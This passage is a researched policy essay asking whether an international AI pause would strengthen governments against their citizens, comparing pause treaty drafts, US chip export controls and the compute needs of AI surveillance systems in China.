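That comparison assumes that governments would adopt a whole plan. Alexander worries that a government could ban new open-weight models, as Plan A does after 2030, without requiring companies to publish their algorithms. The public would lose access to new models that nobody can withdraw, and would get nothing in return. The Trump administration has already imposed some restrictions separately. In January 2026, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, it required AI chipmakers to verify who their customers are and how securely the chips are kept. Alexander mentions these rules to show that Plan A's controls on chips are less extraordinary than critics claim. They also suggest that a government can tighten its control of AI hardware without agreeing to make anything more widely available.

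*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* (1a3orn, 2026) makes a similar criticism of Plan A's privacy rules. The United States and China could destroy each other's compute if the deal broke down, but nothing comparable would stop either government from reading its citizens' conversations with chatbots. Kokotajlo replied that governments could turn authoritarian under any of the plans, and that Plan A would at least put frontier AI in more hands and let the public see how companies train it.

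A commenter called Thane took the criticism further, arguing that every plan to spread power has a similar version that gives the power to whoever carries it out, and that they would always choose that version. Thane made an exception for a complete shutdown. This seems too generous, because a shutdown also has such a version, in which the security services exempt themselves. As *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues, the danger is greater where democracy is already weakening, because politicians there could more easily use controls on compute to stay in office.

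## The case for restricting rivals or uses instead of capability

Many opponents of a general pause still want restrictions on AI. Some openly want to preserve an international advantage by having democracies keep building stronger models while denying authoritarian states the means to catch up. Others fear that controlling access to AI would give governments too much power at home, so they would let capability grow and use the law to limit what people and institutions do with it.

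### A lead for democracies

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that the political systems that build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use, so democracies should stay ahead. It describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and military.

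Anthropic thinks computing power will decide between the two. It cites an analysis of company plans that found Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Yet in May American models were only several months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic attributes this narrow lead to smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It wants Washington to close these routes and promote exports of American AI.

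A study that Anthropic cites estimates that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Carlsmith uses an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months. At that rate, an elevenfold advantage equals about 28 months of algorithmic progress (8 × log₂ 11). The true lead would be shorter because Chinese labs' compute would grow too, so a lead of 12 to 24 months is arithmetically reasonable.

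A longer lead would also make a slowdown easier. Anthropic expects companies in a close race to skip safety measures and governments to avoid regulating them. It also thinks safety talks with China would go best if the United States were well ahead. By Amodei's reasoning, democracies could then slow down for at most 12 to 24 months without losing their lead.

The paper argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and punishment, and that powerful AI may remove this need. If so, keeping stronger AI from the Chinese Communist Party protects Chinese citizens from their own government. The same reasoning applies to Americans unless their institutions can restrain their government, and Anthropic assumes that they can. None of its three policy proposals restricts what the American government may do with AI at home, and it wants democracies to adopt AI faster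 in both the public sector and business. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the proposals, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

### Keeping AI from rogue actors

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish states from everyone else more than they distinguish democracies from autocracies. They expect the superpowers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Their nonproliferation policy targets terrorists and small pariah states, which are harder to deter.

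The policy would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license naming the recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they were supposed to be. Chips could report their location, shut down if someone moved them across a border, or require periodic authorization to keep working. AI companies would protect their models well enough to keep out terrorists, though probably not a superpower's best spies. States would agree to ban publishing the parameters of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

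Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own, which would make a treaty "toothless". Hendrycks has since called for a halt to the biggest training runs, as described above. The two positions overlap, because the 2025 strategy also expects to delay superintelligence, though through mutual threats of sabotage instead of a promise to stop.

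Inside a country, nonproliferation favors the state almost by definition. There are good reasons to keep an AI with a virologist's skills from the public, but governments often call their opponents terrorists, and a government that authorizes chips can also refuse to authorize them. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. To spread power, they suggest giving each citizen a key to a share of the country's compute that only that citizen could activate or lease out. People could then withhold compute as workers can now withhold labor. This might help in a country where courts protect property, but elsewhere the government that issued the keys could presumably cancel them.

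### How chip controls restrain one side

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. American companies need a license to sell the chips there, but the controls don't limit how many they can use themselves. The controls therefore slow AI development in China but not in the United States.

For years the controls had a large gap. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a third country. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

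A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows this gap. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the rule is meant to bring limits on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Compute is significant if its total processing performance is above 12 million, and linked data centers count as one. Data centers that already provide this much have 90 days to get a license.

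Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H100s would need nearly eight months to train the 100-billion-parameter model described in the first section. Chinese labs that want to compete at the frontier need far more computing power than that, so the rule could hold them back considerably. But even at 10 percent of their top speed, the same chips could run the finished model on about 30 million 1,000-token messages a day, so the rule would still allow people's mail to be read on a large scale.

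Chinese security agencies would hardly need to rent chips abroad, since they can use Chinese ones. They might also get American chips, because the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register lets exporters apply to sell China certain chips, up to half the volume they sell for use in the United States. Face matching needs even less computing power. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* reports that the cost of training an image classifier to the same level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months.

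The best objection to relying on a democratic lead to prevent repression is therefore that adequate AI is enough for police. Anthropic's own example, Xinjiang, supports this. Chinese state security agencies there combined face recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance, and they had built much of this system before the chip controls began. Anthropic replies that frontier AI would make such systems cheaper, more pervasive and more sophisticated. That is plausible, but a two-year lead would delay those improvements by only two years. Anthropic wants democracies to use that time to set norms for AI, but it is hard to see why the police in Xinjiang would follow them.

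The controls might help people more in countries that buy surveillance technology from China. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, China can export its older chips because it meets its own needs with American ones. If China had to keep its chips at home, a small autocracy might find it harder to set up AI surveillance, though cameras and face matching would probably remain affordable.

Chip controls also affect countries that aren't rivals. The November rule requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, so an American cloud company can build a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. This directly preserves the international advantage. The controls don't affect the domestic advantage in the United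 States, where police and intelligence agencies can use any chips they can afford.

Supporters of a democratic lead agree that a pause would leave existing AI in place and that this AI already helps rulers, at least in China. But they expect stronger AI to make repression easier rather than offset that advantage, and they doubt that a pause would stop China from building it. Anthropic describes the competition as having no finish line, so the restrictions these supporters favor could last as long as any pause.

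### Rules for uses, and resilience

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a disagreement about whether to regulate AI models or their uses. Supporters of use-based rules want to leave developers free to experiment, while supporters of model-based rules want to put the burden on developers so that users are free to apply AI as they see fit. A capability pause is a model-based rule, and the users it left free would include the police. A use-based law could stop officers from identifying demonstrators with facial recognition software, old or new, provided the government obeyed its own law.

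Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider AI a transformative technology but expect people and organizations to adapt to it much more slowly than models improve. They criticize AI executives who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and they think some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake when they treat slowing capability as the main way to keep people safe. They are also wary of legal restrictions on use that protect existing institutions for their own sake, such as bans on legal advice from AI. They want to reform institutions and build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

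If they are right about the pace of adoption, a pause would change less than either side expects. A police force that took ten years to connect today's models to its records would keep gaining power throughout a ten-year pause. Without a pause, it would also be slow to adopt stronger models.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their general view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They explain their objection to nonproliferation most fully in a later essay from the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. But the basic techniques of AI are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. Narayanan and Kapoor regard export controls as a modest measure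 that buys a few months at most. A government that wanted more time would have to restrict open-weight models and public access to the strongest closed ones, then license new releases. Since AI won't be the last dangerous digital technology, they expect these restrictions to permanently expand the government's power over what people can build, publish and research.

The essay's most useful precedent is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions. If they had lasted, they would have denied the public a tool that protects people from criminals and the state. The precedent also counts against the prediction of permanent expansion, because the government gave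 way.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather pay for better defenses, such as rewards for people who report software flaws, AI security testing for hospitals and schools, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In a World Bank presentation, Narayanan also counted a free press and equitable labor markets as defenses. Those two matter most for a government's advantage over its own citizens, since newspapers can expose police abuses and workers with secure incomes can afford to protest.

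Defenders also need access to good models. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers. Companies that make money from open models have an obvious interest in saying so, but the point about providers is sound, because a government that wanted to cut off its critics could pressure three companies much more easily than it could recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

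Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, doubts that spreading AI widely would end well. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca, Bourgon found it hard to imagine a stable world with ever more capable dual-use models, and asked whether a model that could help design drugs or a bioweapon should be open-source. A devastating attack could also give a government an excuse to take emergency powers, which would defeat the purpose of spreading AI widely.

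Kapoor and Narayanan reply that attackers still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make all of these harder to get. They also argue that nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden, since one breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo it before anyone had built other defenses. They point out that programs have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years, and that defenders benefited because the programs were freely available. That comparison is weaker now that AI can also carry out attacks. Anthropic says that its Claude Mythos Preview can find flaws and combine them into an attack on its own. But Anthropic also reports that Firefox's developers, with access to the model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic chose who got that access, so the result is better evidence for giving strong models to defenders than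 for giving them to everyone.

Resilience depends on governments, which is a more serious problem when the concern is entrenchment. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that Washington has neglected it, because it takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict companies. Autocrats have another reason to neglect it, since a free press and independent courts threaten their power. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly answer that a government unwilling to protect its critics shouldn't also get control over AI models. Citizens of such a state would keep the open models they already had, but these would help them little if the police had the same models and everyone's phone records.

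On the five-part claim, the resilience camp mostly shares the critics' worries about exemptions and duration, and it doubts that a pause could hold capability down. It is less sure whether stronger AI would even the balance of power, because it expects institutions to determine who benefits. This position leaves some room for a short pause. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts", though a government that used that time to install cameras would emerge stronger.

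## What the proposed agreements stop and what they leave running

The first two steps of the claim are that an agreement would stop developers from building stronger general-purpose models and that it would not restrict the AI that governments already use. Both depend on the agreement's wording, and several groups have drafted terms detailed enough to check them.

The longest text is the 2025 draft by Scher and three other MIRI researchers, which has fifteen articles with commentary. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a shorter treaty built around a single ban. Plan A and its shutdown variant, Plan S, are scenarios with policy supplements, so their terms are looser. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, lists the policies it wants from a treaty and a new international agency. The EU's AI Act is the only one of the six in force. It shows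 what legislators were willing to exempt when they regulated the same models, though it isn't a pause.

| Text | Threshold | Existing models | Inference | Narrow systems | Military and security use | Research limits | Exit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed above 10²² | Stay in use; post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP | Allowed; monitored sites for clusters above 16 H100s | Free below 10²² FLOP; special permission possible above 10²⁴ | Same training caps; lighter inspections; no limits on use | Bans or monitors work on general capability and AI chips | Unlimited duration; 12 months' notice and surrender of chips to leave |
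| Plan A | Joint US-Chinese limit that rises over time | Stay in use | Approved models only | Allowed, with logs for dangerous fields | Each side verifies the other's use of compute | Slower algorithmic progress; near-total publication | Pause in the mid-2030s; superintelligence in about 2040 |
| Plan S | Ban on compute-intensive AI research and development | Stay in use | Allowed | Small-scale work continues | Declarations and inspections of compute | No large-scale research | No fixed date |
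| Miotti's treaty | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; regulation above 10²¹ | Ban on possession above 10²⁴ | Ban above 10²⁴ | Free below 10²¹ FLOP | Same ban as for civilians | None; the cap falls as algorithms improve | An agency may lift the cap on evidence of safety |
| PauseAI's proposal | 10²⁵ FLOP, 10¹² parameters or 86% on the MMLU test | Stay in use | Allowed | Exempt | No separate rule | Possible later limits on publishing algorithms | Proof and scientific consensus that alignment is solved |
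| EU AI Act | No ban; extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Older models must comply by August 2027 | Allowed | Rules depend on the use | Excluded if the purpose is exclusively military, defense or national security | Exempts scientific research | Permanent law |

The texts would treat the same model differently. Training the 100-billion-parameter model from the first section took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The MIRI draft would let a police ministry that already had a copy keep running it, although nobody could train another model on that scale. Miotti's treaty would make everyone, including the ministry, give up their copies. The EU Act would not presume that the model had high-impact capabilities, because training it took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. PauseAI's compute limit wouldn't cover the model either, but it also sets a limit based on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and a well-made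 model of that size could exceed that limit.

### Training and chips under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. Each country promises not to conduct banned runs or permit them on its territory, so the same limits apply to its army and intelligence agencies as to companies.

Before a training run that needs approval, the agreement's technical body gets all the training code and supervised access to the data. Inspectors from both the United States and China then have to approve the run in writing at the site. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a Portuguese model with 10²³ FLOP would need both countries' consent. This would give the two leading states a great deal of power over AI development in every other country that joined.

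Models that already exist stay in use. Scher and colleagues put the number of models above the cap at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025. Developers had published the parameters of many of them, so nobody could stop people from running them. The draft does limit how far anyone can adapt these models, with a ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP, but that is a generous limit. Even without asking for approval, a police contractor could use 10²² FLOP to post-train the ministry's model on

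10²² ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 17 billion tokens

which is about 33 million crime reports of 500 tokens each.

Developers had already exceeded the cap. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. At first, every new model would therefore be weaker than the best old ones, and the owners of those older models would have an advantage that nobody could lawfully match. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, but a country without a frontier model could not train one as long as the cap held.

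To enforce the caps, governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. The owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models, while inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic confirmed that nobody was training a large new one. The technical body could also require slow connections between chips, since training passes much more data between them than inference does. A ministry could still use existing models to read as much intercepted mail as before.

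But the draft would slow the growth of inference. It restricts research into better AI chips and better ways to make them, and the agreement's governing council could limit annual chip production. Belrose's point about cheaper hardware therefore applies less to this draft than to most, and the AI that a government kept would improve more slowly.

Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that those models could speed up work on superintelligence by much. They accept that if models could automate a substantial part of AI research, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive. By July 2026, employees of the leading companies were saying that AI development was becoming automated, so an agreement signed now might need those controls. Controls on inference could restrict what the public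 does with AI far more than a cap on training would.

Plan S resembles the MIRI draft in its main effect. It bans large-scale AI research and development but lets consumers keep access to existing models. Enforcement relies on declarations of compute and physical inspections. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world follows Plan S for about six months in 2029 before moving on to Plan A.

### Surveillance and military systems

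No article of the MIRI draft bans, limits or exempts surveillance or military AI by name. Scher and colleagues warn in their overview of AI risks that AI used for mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression could concentrate power to an extreme degree. But they wrote the articles to prevent superintelligence, and it is unrelated to most police software.

The exemption for narrow systems is broad. The draft permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modeling and robotics, as long as the work doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. A program that matches faces would easily qualify. In their notes on the definition of AI, Scher and colleagues list image recognition, along with spellcheck, as an example of the "obviously-safe" software that a final text should leave out. That description is reasonable if the danger is superintelligence,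 but police can also use image recognition to identify people from photographs of a protest.

The technical body may also authorize training narrow systems above 10²⁴ FLOP for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe, unless the United States or China objects. A government could apply to train a huge surveillance model under this rule. Either country might veto the application if the model could help with spying abroad, but neither would have much reason to do so for the sake of the people under surveillance.

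Military and intelligence data centers would get lighter inspections, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues expect that some of these agencies may not want any monitoring. Inspectors would still have to establish that nobody there was doing dangerous AI work. Scher and colleagues admit that treating sites unequally could look unfair. How thorough the inspections are makes little difference to a government's own citizens, because an inspector who found a ministry using its computers to read private messages would have no violation to report.

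The closest thing to a limit on how AI is used is in an appendix on reaching the agreement in stages. In the first stage, the United States and China would promise to avoid unspecified uses of AI. They would also promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including election systems. The promise on cyberattacks might protect elections from foreign governments, but it would not stop a government from interfering in its own elections.

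*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same caps but no exemption for research on specific applications. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models, including improvements that make AI more efficient to use. Research on face matching could break that rule if it improved methods that frontier models also use. Governments would also find it harder to get permission for a very large surveillance model, because two thirds of a fifteen-member council would have to agree. Police could still use their finished software as they liked.

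Miotti's treaty is much stricter with governments. Each state would prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Because the ban covers possession, governments would have to give up large models they already have, which none of the other texts would require. Anyone developing or using a system between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to follow appropriate regulations. Miotti's examples include rules that protect fundamental rights, a rare mention of civil liberties in a pause proposal. However, each government would write its own regulations, and most face-matching systems would fall below the 10²¹ FLOP threshold.

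The ban on possession would also be hard to enforce evenly. A finished model fits on a few hard drives, so an army could hide a copy much more easily than a large training run. Citizens could keep copies too, but the police can search their homes. The treaty would have states report their own large concentrations of advanced chips and negotiate over inspections by independent evaluators. Until they agreed on inspections, a government could enforce the ban against its critics while secretly breaking it. Each government would also need a tested plan for cutting off public access to a dangerous model, and could use that plan against a model it merely disliked.

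The EU's AI Act, by contrast, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" under Article 2(3). The exclusion applies whoever operates them, so a private contractor working for an intelligence service gets the same exemption as the service. If the service passes a system on to ordinary police, the Act applies to the new use, and it puts some limits on biometric policing. Companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must also notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If they do, they can train models of any size.

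A pause treaty with the same exclusion would stop companies while defense ministries kept building stronger models, which is what critics predict in the harsher version of their argument. Neither the MIRI draft nor Miotti's treaty contains such an exclusion, but neither text needed the approval of a defense ministry, as a real treaty would.

### What sixteen chips can do

Under the MIRI draft, anyone could still keep up to sixteen H100s outside the monitored facilities. Each performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with the 16-bit numbers common in training. If sixteen ran at 40 percent of their top speed for a year, or 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, they would perform

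16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

That is a fifth of the amount the draft bans, so the cluster would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, because they assume 50 percent of top speed and 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast.

The owner would reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for needing approval, after about 18 days, and could therefore train about twenty small models a year without breaking the rules. By ignoring the rules, the owner could spend the whole year training one model with 7 billion parameters on nearly 5 trillion tokens. Doing so would have little point, because anyone could legally download a better open-weight model.

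Sixteen chips are more than enough for narrow systems. If training a face-matching program takes 7 × 10¹⁰ operations per photograph and its developer passes 40 million photographs through it twenty times, the total is about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The cluster could perform that in less than three hours. Even at a tenth of its top speed, it could also run the ministry's 100-billion-parameter model on nearly 700,000 messages of 1,000 tokens a day. The ministry could do both without declaring any chips. An opposition party could buy the same hardware for half a million dollars, but it would not have the identity photographs or the intercepted messages.

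### How long a fixed cap would hold

The caps limit computation, and better algorithms need less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which is close to the figure Carlsmith uses. On that trend, developers could train a model as good as gpt-oss-120B, which took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, under a cap of 10²⁴ after

log₃(5 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10²⁴) = log₃ 5 ≈ 1.5 years

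If researchers were free to improve algorithms, a fixed compute cap would set developers back at first, but they would return to today's frontier within a few years and then pass it. After about 4.2 years, they could match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) therefore assumes that a compute cap alone would not pause AI development. Uninspected clusters would also become more useful. After about three years, a year of training on sixteen H100s could produce a model as good as gpt-oss-120B.

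One remedy is to keep lowering the cap. Miotti's treaty doesn't ban research, and its members would meet at least once a year to review the cap, knowing that it would have to fall. To hold capability constant, they would have to cut the cap to a third of its level every year. After a year and a half it would be about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s can perform that many in a year, so inspectors would have to start monitoring smaller clusters. If they lowered the monitoring threshold at the same rate as the cap, it would fall from sixteen H100s to one in two and a half years. Scher and colleagues point out that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

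The draft agreement would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered computers, and better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to monitor. Governments would have to penalize violations, and inspectors could interview researchers and track where they worked.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 research staff, a manageable number. But perhaps tens of millions of people have at least a basic technical knowledge of AI, and a single good idea could undo years of enforcement. According to one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

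Under Plan A, research would be published, and governments wouldn't try to keep algorithms secret. They would try to get most further progress from larger training runs, which inspectors can count. *Introducing Plan A* describes moving AI chips into licensed and audited data centers. Rodriguez and Cox, who presented the plan for 80,000 Hours, describe compute limits that companies can trade. General-purpose models would keep improving until the pause in the mid-2030s, so the first step of the claim hardly applies before then.

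The first step holds for longer under an agreement that restricts research, or under one that keeps lowering its limits and extends inspections to ever smaller computers. Either would require governments to have more power over their own people than a fixed cap would. But a fixed cap would hold capability down for only a few years, which might not be long enough to entrench anyone.

### How a pause would end

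Most people who propose a pause want it to end once AI is safe, but earlier treaties are little help in deciding when that is. Finke looked at arms control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None specified a result that would end the whole treaty. They mainly set out how a country could leave before the treaty had achieved its goal.

Finke judges possible conditions for raising a compute cap mainly by how closely they track the actual risk. The other criteria are how much freedom they leave each state, how easily the parties can check them, and whether earlier treaties used them successfully. A fixed end date is easy to check and familiar to diplomats, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer, and developers can spend the last months preparing to restart. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness would track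 the risk more closely, though the parties might disagree about how much progress was enough.

Some conditions for lifting the pause would also let anyone who wanted it to continue prolong it. If the cap could rise only after a period without harmful AI incidents, someone could cause incidents on purpose. If it could rise only after a particular country had joined a global AI project, that country could keep the cap in place by staying out. Finke's point is about any group that might gain from the restrictions, but a government that expected stronger AI to help its opponents would have the same incentive.

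Finke recommends that an agreement run for five years while a new organization works out the conditions for raising the cap. These would have to cover AI beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties couldn't settle the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data center to date, to give members time to respond if an outsider started building one.

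The MIRI draft makes it much harder to end the pause than Finke's plan does. Under Finke's plan, countries that wanted to continue the pause would have to persuade the others. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration and lets the council make changes only by consensus, so the countries that wanted to end the pause would have to do the persuading. As long as the United States and China were the council's only members, either could keep the cap in place by itself. Tightening the rules would be easier. In an emergency, the director of the technical body could immediately lower a threshold for thirty days, but keeping it lower would require the council's approval.

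A country could leave the MIRI agreement, but it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other members could still attack its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These terms would make leaving very difficult for a small country. The United States or China might ignore them, since no other country could easily force either to comply.

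None of the proposals makes the end of a pause depend on limits to state power. Miotti would let an international agency lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy advanced AI safely, and PauseAI wants alignment solved first. The MIRI draft comes closest, with its optional condition about concentrated power. Finke's category of catastrophic changes in society might include dictatorship, but Finke's examples are rapid job losses and disruption of international relations.

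If a pause could end only after governments had accepted limits on their own use of AI, a ruler who benefited from the pause could prolong it by refusing the limits. Requiring the limits at the start would make more sense, for example by supplying AI chips only to governments that let independent courts review police surveillance. None of the drafts does this, and China would probably refuse to sign one that did. Scher and colleagues consider no agreement viable without China.

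## Surveillance and policing with AI that a pause would permit

Police have used AI to watch people since the 2010s, long enough for economists and political scientists to measure some of the effects. Their studies are the best available test of the third step of the claim, that the AI a pause leaves in place helps governments more than it helps their opponents. Most of the evidence comes from China, and most of it concerns systems trained with too little computing power for any proposed cap to have stopped them.

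### How a modern system works

Street cameras film faces and number plates, phone companies log which mast each phone is using, and terminals in hotels and stations scan identity cards. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how Pudong, a district of Shanghai, combines such records in a "City Brain". The system tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to waste disposal, and by 2021 it reportedly drew on at least 290,000 cameras.

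A face-matching program first finds the faces in an image. A neural network then turns each face into a list of several hundred numbers. Training has taught the network to produce similar lists for two photographs of the same person and different lists for two strangers. The program compares a new list, a, with a stored one, b:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Facial recognition software reports a match if the similarity score between two faces is above a threshold. With a lower threshold, it flags more of the people the police want, but also more people who merely look like them.

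Searching a whole population this way is quick. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) reports that a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system in August 2018 that would cover at least 30 million people. If each face is stored as 512 numbers, comparing a new face with all 30 million takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations, so a single H100 chip at a tenth of its top speed could run more than 3,000 searches a second. Accuracy is the harder problem, because a program that wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers would return about 30 wrong people per search.

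Phone data can reduce the 30 to one if only one of them had a phone near the camera at the time. Combining sources also makes it harder to hide. Ryan and colleagues report that after the 2022 protests against China's Covid lockdowns, the authorities traced and visited even demonstrators who had covered their faces.

To combine databases, the police have to work out which entries concern the same person. An identity number makes this easy. Without one, software compares names, birth dates and addresses. Some uses of the combined records need no AI. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police surveillance program that the central government approved in 2001. When someone on a blacklist for petitioning the government books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

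Risk scoring turns the combined records into a number, often by giving each fact a weight and adding up the results. Shanghai's 206 System, which helps prosecutors decide whether to detain a suspect, uses more than 50 variables, including occupation, assets and credit history. In Xinjiang, early versions of the police platform misclassified some people as high risk, and officers had orders to follow the platform without question.

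Language models, the newest part of AI surveillance, can sort messages, summarize case files and draft reports. Older filters looked for banned words. Weber's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, a 2025 report for the National Endowment for Democracy, explains that language models can also recognize anger at a political system. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its City Brain had added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. Ryan and colleagues caution that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate, and think city brains are still at an early stage in using generative AI.

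AI companies see a little of this work when officials use their products. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool. The operators said the tool would inform Chinese security services about protests in Western countries. The tool seemed to run on a version of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, so banning the accounts could not shut it down. In October 2025 OpenAI described another banned user, who had wanted help with a proposal for a system to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. The request is evidence of interest in such a system, but it doesn't establish that anyone built one.

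### What the parts take to train

The table estimates the compute needed to train each part from scratch and compares it with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level in both the MIRI draft and Miotti's treaty.

| Part | Assumed training | FLOP | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding people and vehicles in video | 1 million images, 100 passes, 5 × 10¹¹ operations per image | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.005% |
| Matching faces | 40 million photographs, 20 passes, 7 × 10¹⁰ operations per photograph | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.006% |
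| Joining records | 100 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0006% |
| Scoring risk | 50 variables, 10 million records, 100 passes | 3 × 10¹¹ | Under a trillionth |
| Transcribing speech | 1.5 billion parameters, 700,000 hours of audio, 3 passes | 3 × 10²¹ | 0.3% |
| Small language model | 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7 × 10²³ | 70% |
| Large language model | 100 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | 600% |

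These figures are rough. The speech figure, for example, assumes that the program divides each second of audio into 50 pieces and treats each piece like a token. But even if the figures were off by a factor of ten, only the language models would be near the cap. The risk score needs so little compute that a phone could train it in seconds.

The cap therefore restricts only the newest part of the system, and within that part it restricts new models more than old ones. The small language model in the table is about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can already download. DeepSeek-R1 is a post-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, which exceeds the cap. Hangzhou could keep R1 under the MIRI draft but would have to go back to smaller models under Miotti's treaty.

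### How surveillance can improve under a cap

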